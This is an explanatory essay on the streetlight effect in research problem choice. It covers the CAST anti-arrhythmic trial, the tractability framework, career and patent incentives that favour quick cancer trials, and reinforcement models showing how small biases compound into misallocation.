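# The streetlight effect in research priorities: how small biases in problem choice can add up to large misallocation

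## What is the streetlight effect, and when is it a mistake?

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easy rather than where the answer is likely to be. Writers on science use the term for habits ranging from a doctor's reliance on a convenient test to a whole field's preference for questions its instruments can handle. The effect can influence research priorities, which are how a scientific community divides its people and money among problems. Much of that division results from problem choice, a researcher's decision about which question to work on. If researchers favour questions on which progress is easy, their field will be biased in the same direction, and its bias may become much larger than that of any one researcher.

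The streetlight effect is named after a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man on his hands and knees under a streetlight, looking for his wallet. The policeman asks whether he dropped it there. The man says he more likely dropped it across the street, but the light is better here. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the joke to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where a man who has lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square. The drunk, the policeman and the lamppost appear together in a 1945 joke dictionary that O'Toole had quoted in an earlier posting. In a similar story, Nasreddin, a character in Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. The Persian version is undated, so it is hard to say whether the American joke descends from it.

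The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to criticise science. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) he wrote of "the principle of the drunkard's search", which he thought had spoiled much work in the behavioural sciences. He applied the criticism to his own profession too, because he thought philosophers of science polished an idealised logic of research and neglected the reasoning that scientists actually use. Noam Chomsky has told the same joke as a description of how science works rather than a criticism, and added that science has no other choice.

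Both men could be right, because the joke fits two different situations. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short post on the blog The Universe of Disco, distinguishes them. Searching under the lamp is a waste of time for someone who knows the wallet is in the dark alley, but if he has no idea where it is, it makes sense to check the lit patch first, as long as he is prepared to search the alley afterwards.

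### Proxies, samples and problems

The phrase covers at least three practices: measuring an easy proxy instead of the thing researchers care about, sampling where it is easy and generalising from there, and choosing an easy problem over a harder one. In *Streetlight Effects*, a chapter on medical research, Khurana (2023) describes convenient data and surrogate markers (measurements that stand in for an outcome such as death) as typical forms, and attributes their appeal to low risk.

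The anti-arrhythmic heart drugs of the 1980s are a grim example of relying on an easy proxy. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and those who do are at higher risk of sudden death. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. A portable monitor can measure that effect in a day or so, but measuring the effect on deaths takes hundreds of patients and many months. Doctors prescribed the drugs widely, believing that a steadier rhythm meant fewer deaths.

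The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that belief. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to receive the drug or a placebo. Judged by the proxy, the treatment had already worked in everyone they compared. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch.

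Popular versions of the story are less reliable. Discover magazine reported that the drugs killed about 56,000 heart-attack patients a year and that patients who took them were one-third as likely to survive. The second claim cannot be right, because the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The first depends on how many people nationwide were taking the drugs, which a trial of 1,500 patients cannot show.

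The case is also a less pure example of the streetlight effect than it looks. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, retells a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman in which experts disagreed about the proxy from early on. Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who himself promoted the theory that extra beats bring on sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The US drug regulator and the drug companies then held a joint conference on whether trials for approval should count deaths or suppressed beats. Joel Morganroth, who led the expert panel and had company support, prevented critical discussion of the theory, and the cheaper measure, suppressed beats, prevailed. Leefmann assumes that Holman's account is correct without testing it. If it is, the proxy prevailed partly because of firms with money at stake, and not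 only because heartbeats were easy to count. Ease may likewise be only part of the reason when other fields crowd around something easy.

Sampling an easy place becomes a mistake at a different step, when researchers generalize the result too far. A psychologist can reasonably run a first study on undergraduates at her own university to test an idea cheaply, but she would be wrong to report the result as a fact about people in general. The CAST investigators said that nobody knew whether their result held for other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors nevertheless extended it from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

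A researcher can choose an easy problem without making any error of measurement or inference. Everything a geneticist publishes on a familiar gene can be right while, as Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero note, many less-studied genes may offer better opportunities for treatment. Any loss consists of work that nobody did, and no trial will reveal it. This is the form of the streetlight effect that matters for research priorities. It is also the form in which a mistake is hardest to identify, because ease is a good reason to prefer one problem to another.

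### Why ease ought to count

A framework from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money and careers do the most good, helps people decide how much weight to give ease when choosing a problem. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, devised it around 2013, and others later made it quantitative. The first of its three criteria, importance, is how much good solving a problem would do. The second, tractability, is how much progress a given amount of added effort would bring; the quantitative version measures added effort as a percentage of existing effort. The third, neglectedness, is how little effort the problem already receives, which matters because one newcomer adds proportionally more to a small group than to a large one.

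Multiplying the three factors gives the good that one more researcher would do. In a hypothetical case, fifty people work on a problem whose solution would be worth 1,000 units of good, and each 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of it. A fifty-first researcher adds 2% to the effort and solves 0.2% of the problem, contributing 2 units. The same person would contribute 1 unit to a problem that was half as tractable but otherwise identical, so choosing the easier problem would not be a mistake.

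If nobody has any way to attack a problem, that alone is enough reason not to work on it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that during his time at Bell Labs, nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a way to attack them, even though any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gave a broader defence of searching under the streetlight. He conceded that, in hindsight, cardiologists should have run a long study of deaths. But long studies are expensive, and scientists often cannot cleanly measure what matters, so they measure what they can and hope that it turns out to be relevant. He also thought that scientists differ from the drunk in the joke, who learns almost nothing about his wallet by searching under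 the lamp, because a scientist who works on an easy question often picks up clues to a harder one. People's capacity to reason is limited too, which is why the mathematician George Pólya told students who were stuck on a problem to solve an easier, related one first. Muehlhauser advised starting with the easy questions and using the clues they provide to move on to harder ones.

GiveWell was one of Muehlhauser's examples. It began with global health because the evidence there was good, even though Karnofsky suspected that the best opportunities lay elsewhere. Even there, one prominent estimate put the cost of a deworming treatment at $3.41 per year of healthy life, until GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet. Correcting them raised the estimate about a hundredfold. Muehlhauser guessed that GiveWell learned to evaluate charities faster in global health than it would have among political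 campaigns, where such errors are harder to catch, though he admitted that this comparison was speculative.

The second step is the weak point in this defence, because the advice to start with the easy part doesn't ensure that a researcher returns to the original problem. One of Muehlhauser's readers imagined a researcher who sets out to settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. She splits off an easier question in information theory, finds that she can solve more problems and gain more reputation there, and forgets her original goal.

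Karnofsky had gone further in 2011, suggesting that perhaps people should stay under the light. He argued that research on topics researchers are good at studying has unplanned benefits, and suggested that the technology behind the internet may have done more for political engagement than studies of political engagement ever did. Muehlhauser fairly replied that he was asking how to tackle a hard question, while Karnofsky was asking whether to tackle it at all. Karnofsky's is the harder challenge for problem choice, but it does not make ease valuable in itself. If easy work has spillovers, they belong in the estimate of how much good the work does, and a researcher who has counted them there has no reason to add a bonus for ease.

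### When ease counts twice

The streetlight effect becomes a mistake when it involves tractability bias, which means giving ease more weight in choosing problems than its contribution to the value of the work justifies. To detect this bias, we need some idea of how researchers would divide their effort without it, which requires knowing how quickly returns fall as more people work on a problem.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed as a rule of thumb that total returns in an area with many disparate problems tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of resources brings about the same gain. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same rule in 1978, because first-rate discoveries seemed to arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States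 show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that it may have other causes.

The rule yields a simple benchmark, which is an illustration and not a published finding. Suppose that the total value of a community's work is

V = w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂) + … + wₙ ln(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the share of effort that problem i receives and wᵢ is a weight proportional to its importance times its tractability. The shares sum to 1, and so do the weights. A little more effort on problem i then adds value at the rate wᵢ/xᵢ, which is high where the weight is large and the field is empty. The ideal allocation is the division at which moving one more researcher between problems would gain nothing, so wᵢ/xᵢ has to be the same for every problem, and since both sets of numbers sum to 1, that can only happen when each share equals its weight. A problem with 30% of the weight should get 30% of the people.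 Tractability is already inside the weight, so nobody has to adjust for it again.

If two problems are equally important and equally tractable, the ideal is to have half the researchers on each. If three-quarters of them work on one, a newcomer would do three times as much good on the other. Misallocation is the gap between the actual and ideal divisions, measured by the value lost. Under this formula, one can express that loss as the share of researchers wasted. A 60/40 split between the two problems does as much good as an ideal split with 2% fewer researchers, but the waste rises to 13% at 75/25 and 40% at 90/10.

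If one of the problems is twice as tractable as the other, the weights become two-thirds and one-third. A community that puts two-thirds of its people on the easier problem is then behaving sensibly, even if the split looks lopsided. If its members count ease twice, the split becomes 80/20 and the community loses about 5% of its effort, a real but small loss.

The benchmark depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns than the rule predicts at the start of a field and lower ones near its end, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found something closer to a square root in young fields. With square-root returns, the ideal split in the last example is 80/20, the same split that looked biased under logarithmic returns. Some problems also need a large minimum outlay. For example, raising the budget for a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2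 million would have achieved almost nothing. The formula also implies, implausibly, that leaving any problem completely untouched is infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

One can also argue that ease should rarely outweigh importance. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in effort, for the same 10% chance. Few problems that people seriously consider seem that hard, so tractability may vary by a factor of about a hundred among them, while importance can vary by far more. The argument again depends on logarithmic returns, and it fails for problems like Hamming's, which nobody can attack, and for fields so empty that no organisation exists to spend the money. Where it holds, difficulty is not a good reason to pass over a problem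 thousands of times as important.

The claim about whole research communities, that a slight preference for tractable problems can leave a field far from its ideal allocation, goes well beyond the 5% example. It has three parts, each of which can be tested. The first is that researchers favour easy problems by more than ease adds to the value of the work. A crowded field doesn't prove this, because it may deserve that much attention. The second is that most researchers share this bias, so it pushes them in the same direction, whereas scattered errors would largely cancel. The third is that past work on a problem attracts further work, which makes the final split much more lopsided than the preferences that started it.

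## Why do researchers favour tractable problems?

A researcher may pick the easier of two problems because she has judged, correctly, that she will get more done there. She may also pick it because failing at the harder one would end her career. Avoiding that risk is reasonable, but the risk falls on her and not on the people who would benefit from the research. Her own security adds nothing to the value of the work, so her choice shows tractability bias even though her reasoning is sound. A researcher can also make the same choice by mistake, for example by quitting a promising problem because being stuck is unpleasant. Pointing out the mistake may correct it, but the career risk remains until someone changes the incentives.

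### Deadlines and safe papers

Suppose a hundred researchers on two-year posts must each choose between a project that will certainly produce one modest result and one with a 30% chance of a result five times as valuable. Their funder should want all of them to choose the riskier project, because the expected total is then worth 150 modest results instead of 100. But each researcher who does so has a 70% chance of reaching the job market with nothing to publish, and can't spread that risk over a hundred careers as the funder can.

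Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to measure whether science rewards such gambles enough. They took about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts that the US National Library of Medicine had tagged with chemical names, and linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same abstract. A later paper could repeat a known link, connect two known chemicals for the first time, or bring in a new chemical. Between 1983 and 2008, repeats made up 85.8% of the links in published papers, new pairings 12.4%, and links to new chemicals 1.8%.

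Papers that used the rarer strategies were cited more. Papers from 1983 to 2002 that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new pairing 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who cared only about expected citations should try a new pairing if its chance of success is at least 76% of a repeat's chance (8.38 divided by 11.00), and a new chemical if its chance is at least 65% of a repeat's. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk.

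That conclusion depends on a guess about how often risky projects lead to a publication, because Foster and colleagues could see only the projects that did. If most do, the risk is worth taking. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical authors did. Foster and colleagues also think the hope of such recognition explains why scientists take as many risks as they do.

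Foster and colleagues also argued that the field was becoming too cautious. Untried pairs of chemicals outnumbered known links by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008, yet the mix of strategies hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, so it would have risen sharply even if the number of good opportunities had not. The team acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of untried pairs might be worthless. They still thought scientists were missing opportunities, but they had no way to count the pairs worth trying.

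Existing data and tools, like deadlines, push researchers towards tractable problems. This is largely reasonable, since reusing a dataset or an instrument saves society money and the researcher time. It becomes a bias when a tool increases the number of papers more than it increases knowledge, because researchers' careers depend on papers. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study in which Evans, who also co-wrote the chemistry study, and other colleagues analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI in their papers published more than three times as many as those who did not and advanced faster, and the AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The tools may not account for all of the difference in output, since prolific authors may be quicker to adopt them.

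### The cost of moving

A researcher who leaves a familiar topic has to learn a new one. In *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, Gautheron (2023) looked for the effect of this burden in the careers of 2,094 high-energy physicists, comparing their work in 2000–2009 and 2015–2019. In between, the Large Hadron Collider started up and found only what the standard theory had predicted, while new experiments in astrophysics opened up other questions.

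Gautheron sorted the vocabulary of 186,162 abstracts into 15 research areas and estimated how much attention physicists had shifted from each area to every other. He then used optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that normally starts with the difficulty of each route and calculates the easiest plan for moving things. Gautheron worked backwards, taking the physicists' moves as the plan and inferring the difficulties that would make it an easy one. The inferred difficulty of moving between two areas was high where few physicists already had expertise in both, and this knowledge gap accounted for 58% of the variation in difficulty. Most physicists did not move far, and the middle half redirected between 21% and 40% of their attention.

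Staying close to their own field is partly sensible for researchers, because a year spent learning a new one produces no results for them or for science. The time needed to learn a new field may not be the only reason they stay close. Fields that share experts often share questions, so a discovery in one may make the other a natural next step.

One of Gautheron's examples closely resembles the streetlight effect. Astronomers have observed anomalies that could be due to unseen particles (dark matter) or to a different law of gravity (modified gravity). Attention to dark matter doubled among the physicists he studied. He suggests that they took it up largely because it was a natural extension of their earlier work, whereas modified gravity would have made little use of their expertise. Dark matter may still be the better hypothesis, but his method cannot test whether it is. He assumes that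 funders and institutions have already fixed the final division of effort among topics, and asks only which physicists moved to which topics to reach it. He also excluded anyone with fewer than five papers in either period, and so anyone who had quit the field.

Researchers' work tends to have less impact the further it departs from what they did before. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), by Ryan Hill and colleagues, found this pattern across millions of papers and patents, and also among researchers whom the COVID-19 pandemic had drawn into new work. An anonymous review of the study under its earlier title, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but suggests that the timing of rewards could also explain the result, because early citation counts will understate a pivot's value if recognition comes late. The evaluator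 also questions measuring distance by journal instead of field, and thinks the study neglects the benefits of pivoting.

Newcomers to a topic may be cited less because their work is worse, or because readers don't know them even though their work is equally good. Only worse work is a loss to science. Being unknown harms the researcher, and the harm is large enough that economists have tried to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics.

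Reviewers add to the penalty, with some justification. They can check familiar work more reliably, so favouring it lets fewer bad projects through. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines their judgement in doctoral admissions, where applicants have had little time to build up expertise or contacts that they could lose. It reports that even these applicants face a penalty for changing discipline. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field appears to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, although the study presents this evidence as suggestive.

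Applicants who change fields face a penalty in admissions, and those who get in are less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work. If the penalty were pure prejudice, they would have cleared a higher bar than everyone else and should do better afterwards. So admissions committees are probably responding to a real disadvantage, such as missing training. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a department that distrusts outsiders when they apply may continue to distrust them after admitting them.

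### Feeling stuck

Of the pressures towards tractable problems, the discomfort of making no visible progress comes closest to a plain mistake, though none of these studies measures it. John Wentworth has described AI safety researchers flinching from hard problems in roughly this way. The discomfort is still somewhat informative, since a year without progress is evidence that a problem is less tractable than it looked. But researchers make a mistake when they leave a problem that is still the best one available, or persuade themselves that an easier question was the important one all along.

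Quick feedback relieves the discomfort, and it is also useful because a scientist who learns within a week that an idea has failed can try dozens in a year. But some people are drawn to work that rarely gives feedback. Some effective altruists complain that abstract theory attracts too many researchers because it is interesting, carries status and is hard to evaluate. Critics replied that infinite ethics, a common example, occupied about one full-time researcher. If abstract theory does attract people in this way, it partly offsets the preference for quick results, at least among those who enjoy theory.

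Publications, citations and moves between topics show that researchers prefer work that is near, quick or familiar, but none of this evidence shows what the neglected work would have been worth. To tell whether this preference is a bias, researchers would have to estimate that value.

### Cancer trials that end sooner

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines whether companies neglect cancer drugs that take longer to test. A company testing a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, so the trial takes longer when patients already survive for many years. In 2011, results were published from a privately funded trial for metastatic prostate cancer, which has spread, that took 3 years. A trial for localised prostate cancer published the same year took 18 years, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for it.

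The economists combined a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of patient survival. About 10% of patients with metastatic cancer survive for five years, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. About 70% of patients with localised cancer survive that long, and just over 6,000 trials were open to them. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had come back, while only 523 aimed to prevent cancer. Roughly adjusting for the life-years lost to each stage changed the pattern very little.

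A preference for quick trials is not in itself a distortion, since patients benefit sooner from a drug that arrives sooner. Budish and colleagues built a model to separate this good reason from the bad ones. Suppose a company patents a drug at the start of its trials, the trials last t years, and the patent expires in year T. Let δ be the share of a drug's annual value that remains after each further year of waiting, allowing for interest and for the chance that something better replaces the drug. In the simplest version, competitors take all the profits when the patent ends, and the company is no more impatient than society. The company's effective period of sales, as a share of the drug's effective useful life, is then

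1 − δ^(T − t)

which shrinks as the trials get longer.

If δ is 0.9 (chosen for illustration) and the patent lasts 20 years, the company's share is 83% for a drug with a 3-year trial and 19% for a drug with an 18-year trial. Because the slower drug's benefits start 15 years later, it would have to do about five times as much good per year to deserve equal priority from society. But it would have to be about 21 times as profitable per year to earn the company the same return. Only the difference between five and 21 is a bias, and impatient shareholders would widen it.

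Heidi Williams, who co-wrote the study, told Drug Discovery News that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face. A grant or a short post can affect an academic in much the same way as the patent affects the company in this example, since a result that comes after the money has run out may be less useful to the academic even if it is just as valuable to everyone else.

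Budish and colleagues used leukaemias and lymphomas to test whether slow trials were rare only because early cancers offered few scientific opportunities. Regulators let companies test drugs for these blood cancers using surrogate measures such as blood-cell counts, so trials don't have to run longer when patients live longer. Among these cancers, those with longer survival did not attract less research. If blood cancers are a fair guide to other cancers, this suggests that the opportunities existed and that slow feedback was keeping companies away.

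Private and public trials were both rarer where patients survived longer, but the decline was significantly steeper for private trials. This is the more direct evidence of a distortion, because it uses public funders' choices as a rough stand-in for society's. However, a public funder may deliberately take on slow trials because companies won't, in which case the comparison partly measures a division of labour.

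In *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, Barker objects to the data because the registry's help service told him it held only trials with National Cancer Institute sponsorship. That would make its private trials an unrepresentative sample of what companies do, which is a serious problem for the comparison between public and private funders. It is less damaging to the basic pattern, at least for prevention, because only 2.3% of the roughly 15,000 industry-sponsored trials Barker sampled from the larger federal registry listed prevention as their main purpose. He did not match trials across the two registries or repeat the economists' analysis.

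Another objection is weaker. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* claims to contradict the result because companies sponsor many trials for breast, prostate and colorectal cancers, whose patients survive longer than those with stomach or liver cancer. But those cancers may also offer bigger markets, and the paper compares cancers of different organs, so its finding does not address the difference between early and late stages.

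Budish and colleagues used blood cancers as a guide to estimate how much more research other cancers would have attracted with quicker trials, and how much longer patients would have lived as a result. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, they put the loss at around 890,000 years of life. The other studies give no comparable figure. The economists call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it includes more than the effects of misallocation. Shorter trials would help patients even if companies already chose exactly as society would want, so some of the lost years result from slow feedback rather than bias.

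Quicker measures can also repeat the error that the heart-drug trial exposed. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12% of blood-cancer trials used overall survival as their main measure, against 35% of trials in solid tumours, and warns that blood-cancer trials often fail to test whether patients live longer or better. Budish and colleagues did find signs that the extra research on blood cancers had improved health. A good surrogate can draw researchers towards a neglected problem, but someone must first validate it, which is slow work.

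It is uncertain how far the result applies to academic science, since universities don't depend on patents. Publicly funded trials are a closer comparison, and they were also less common where patients survived longer. An ideal planner would choose some of that difference, because earlier results are worth more. The rest may be tractability bias, but nobody can tell how large that bias is without a funder free of deadlines to compare with.

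## How can a small bias become a large misallocation?

Bad choices of problem do little harm to a field overall if they are independent. Suppose 1,000 researchers are choosing between two equally valuable fields. Half of them are twice as likely to pick the first field as the second, and the other half have the opposite preference. All of them are badly biased, yet about 500 end up in each field. Chance typically shifts the split by about 15 people, and the shift is proportionally smaller in a larger community. If all 1,000 instead share a slight preference, and are 10% more likely to pick the first field than the second, the expected split is 524 to 476, and adding more researchers doesn't make the proportions more even.

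Even so, a community split 524 to 476 does as much good as an ideally divided one with 0.1% fewer researchers, which is a very small loss. For a small bias to cause a large misallocation, something has to amplify it. One possible amplifier is reinforcement, in which past work on a problem makes further work on it more likely. Another is a series of selections, in supervision, funding, review and hiring, that all share the same bias.

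### A model with two fields

The following model is an illustration, not a description of any real field. Two equally valuable fields have n₁ and n₂ researchers, so the ideal allocation is half in each. Newcomers arrive one at a time and join field i with probability proportional to

bᵢ × nᵢ^g

where bᵢ is the appeal of the field apart from its size, and g is the strength of reinforcement. The first field is slightly easier, so b₁ is 1.1 and b₂ is 1. If g is 0, newcomers ignore the size of a field. If g is 1, a field with twice as many researchers is twice as attractive, and if g is 2 it is four times as attractive.

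Mathematicians call this kind of process a generalised Pólya urn. In *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) worked out where such processes end up for a wide range of reinforcement rules. They credit the economist Brian Arthur with the idea of using urns to model competing technologies. Electric cars, for example, become more attractive as more people buy them, because more buyers lead to more charging stations. A research field can similarly become more attractive as it gains journals, datasets, supervisors and reviewers.

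When g is below 1, the fields settle at a ratio where newcomers arrive in the same proportion as the researchers who are already there. If r is the ratio of the larger field to the smaller, this means that r = 1.1 × r^g, which gives

r = 1.1^(1/(1 − g))

The bias produces an initial lead of 1.1 to 1. That lead attracts more newcomers, which multiplies the ratio by 1.1^g. The extra lead then multiplies it by 1.1^(g²), and so on. The exponents 1 + g + g² + … add up to 1/(1 − g), which is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9.

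If returns are logarithmic, as in the benchmark for the ideal allocation, the share of effort wasted at a ratio of r is 1 − 2√r/(1 + r).

| Strength of reinforcement (g) | Ratio when the smaller field has 1,000 researchers | Effort wasted at that point | Long-run ratio | Effort wasted in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.1% | 1.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.4% | 1.21 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 3% | 2.59 | 10% |
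| 1 | 2.00 | 6% | no limit | approaches 100% |

The figures for 1,000 researchers assume that each field started with one researcher and that chance plays no part. Strong reinforcement works slowly. At g = 0.9 the ratio should eventually reach 2.59, but it is only about 2.1 when the smaller field has a million researchers, more than almost any real field will ever have. At g = 1 the ratio grows for ever, but it doesn't reach 3 until the smaller field has about 59,000 researchers.

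A 10% bias is therefore harmless in this model unless reinforcement is strong. With a large bias, much weaker reinforcement is enough to do harm. If newcomers are twice as likely to choose the easier field when the two are the same size, a reinforcement strength of 0.5 produces a 4-to-1 split, which wastes 20% of all effort.

### When one field takes nearly everything

If g is above 1, one field gains only a limited number of newcomers, and eventually everyone new joins the other. At g = 1.5, ignoring chance, the less appealing field would stop growing at 121 researchers while the other kept growing. A community split 99 to 1 wastes about 80% of its effort, so a small bias could do real damage when g is above 1.

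However, the bias may not decide which field wins. If each field starts with one researcher and g is 2, the favoured field wins only about 55% of the time. In the other 45%, a few early arrivals happen to pick the less appealing field, which makes it so attractive that nearly everyone follows them. If each field starts with 1,000 researchers, a few chance choices make little difference and the favoured field almost always wins. A head start can still outweigh the 10% preference, though. Under the condition that Gottfried and Grosskinsky derive for large communities, the less appealing field will win at g = 2 if it starts with more than 1.1 times as many researchers as its rival.

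Bias and path dependence (the influence of early, possibly accidental events) are partly competing explanations for a lopsided field. When g is below 1, the bias alone determines the long-run split, but when g is well above 1, early events can outweigh the bias. The claim that path dependence turns a slight preference into a large misallocation is most plausible when g is between these ranges, or when two established fields of similar size begin to compete under strong reinforcement.

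Reinforcement can cause waste even without bias, because later researchers copy the errors of the first few, so those errors don't cancel out. If g is exactly 1, the fields are equally appealing and each starts with one researcher, every final split is equally likely, from nearly all in one field to nearly all in the other. The average waste is then 21%, twice what a 10% bias causes at g = 0.9. It falls to about 2.5% if each field starts with ten researchers. So even when a field is clearly too lopsided, that doesn't prove its members prefer easy problems.

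### The same bias at several stages

A bias can also grow without reinforcement if it acts repeatedly on the same group of projects. Suppose equal numbers of hard and easy projects must pass ten decisions, such as a supervisor's approval, a grant panel, a journal's reviewers and a hiring committee. If easy projects are 10% more likely to pass at every stage, 2.59 easy projects will survive for every hard one, because 1.1^10 ≈ 2.59. This matches the long-run ratio for g = 0.9, and the community again loses 10% of its effort.

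The large misallocation depends on all ten decisions being biased in the same direction. If three of them favoured hard projects by 10%, they would cancel three of the others, and the final ratio would be 1.46, with less than 2% waste.

The best-known demonstration of how a small bias accumulates is about promotion at work rather than research. *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996) modelled a company with eight levels, from 500 jobs at the bottom to 10 at the top, that started with equal numbers of men and women. In each round, 15% of employees left, and the company promoted those with the highest performance scores to fill the vacancies. The simulation gave men slightly higher scores, so that sex accounted for 1% of the variation. By the time all the original staff had left, women held 35% of the top jobs. When sex accounted for 5% of the variation,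 they held 29%.

The simulation shows how a modest bias compounds, but that bias was larger than the figure of 1% suggests. A difference that explains 1% of the variation in scores is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The result after seven promotions is equivalent to men having an advantage of very roughly 10% at each one.

*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), a follow-up involving two of the original authors, modelled companies with 757 to 27,531 managers. Women did better at the upper levels of smaller companies, partly because there were fewer competitions between the bottom and the top. A 5% bias alone did not reduce women's share of the upper levels to the simulation's target of 17%. Other obstacles had more effect when combined with the bias. A division between line and staff jobs alone left women with 25–30% of chief executive posts, but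 adding the 5% bias reduced their share to 5% in large companies.

In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the 1996 simulation and found that its effect needs rather special conditions. The gap between men's and women's ratings has to stay constant, people have to leave at random and at a low rate, and the effect takes decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. It was smaller when more people left, and when leaving depended more on performance.

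Each of these conditions could fail in research. A topic that reviewers find safe in one decade may seem stale in the next. Few projects face ten separate decisions, although a scientist's career may. Scientists also leave for reasons connected with their results. If people working on hard problems leave because they have published little, that could strengthen the bias rather than weaken it.

Meldgin and colleagues also found that a difference in how widely men's and women's scores varied could often matter more than a difference in their averages. If hard problems produce more failures but also more spectacular successes than easy ones, a committee that looks only for spectacular successes will tend to choose people who worked on hard problems, while one that wants a steady publication record will tend to choose people who worked on easy ones. The same research could therefore hurt a researcher's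 chances early in their career but help them later, if they stay in the field that long.

### Lock-in among technologies and songs

Arthur's article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how reinforcement might trap a group with the easier of two options. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and improves slowly as more people use it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but improves three times as fast. Each adopter picks the technology that is worth more at the time, so everyone picks A. If they had all picked B, it would have overtaken A after about 30 adoptions, but B stays at 4 because nobody adopts it. If A is a tractable problem and B a hard one that would become easier with sustained work, researchers keep choosing A and never learn that B would have become more valuable.

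Each adopter in this example judges the options correctly. The group stays with one option because each member would be worse off switching alone, a situation called lock-in.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in is common. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they examined its most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard, which is said to have survived only because typists had already learned it. The claim that the rival Dvorak layout is much faster relied heavily on a 1944 US Navy study. Liebowitz and Margolis found the study badly designed and suspected that August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, was involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists.

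*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) makes the broader objection that an outcome can depend on early accidents without being wasteful. The winning option may be as good as the alternatives, or people may have had no way of knowing that another would turn out better. Lock-in is a real failure only if a better option was known and switching would have been worth the cost. In that case, someone usually has a reason to organise the switch. The owner of technology B could lend it to the first few dozen users for free and earn the money back once B was worth more than A.

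This remedy works less well in research, because nobody owns a neglected question or can charge the people who later work on it. A foundation might still pay the first researchers to take up such a question, but it wouldn't profit. The other half of the objection is more serious, because crowding alone doesn't prove that a better option existed.

Running history several times would show whether the same options win each time. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded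 each song.

Every world had the same songs and similar listeners, so any difference between worlds had to come from chance and from listeners' influence on each other. When listeners could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and success became harder to predict. One song that ranked 26th among listeners who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

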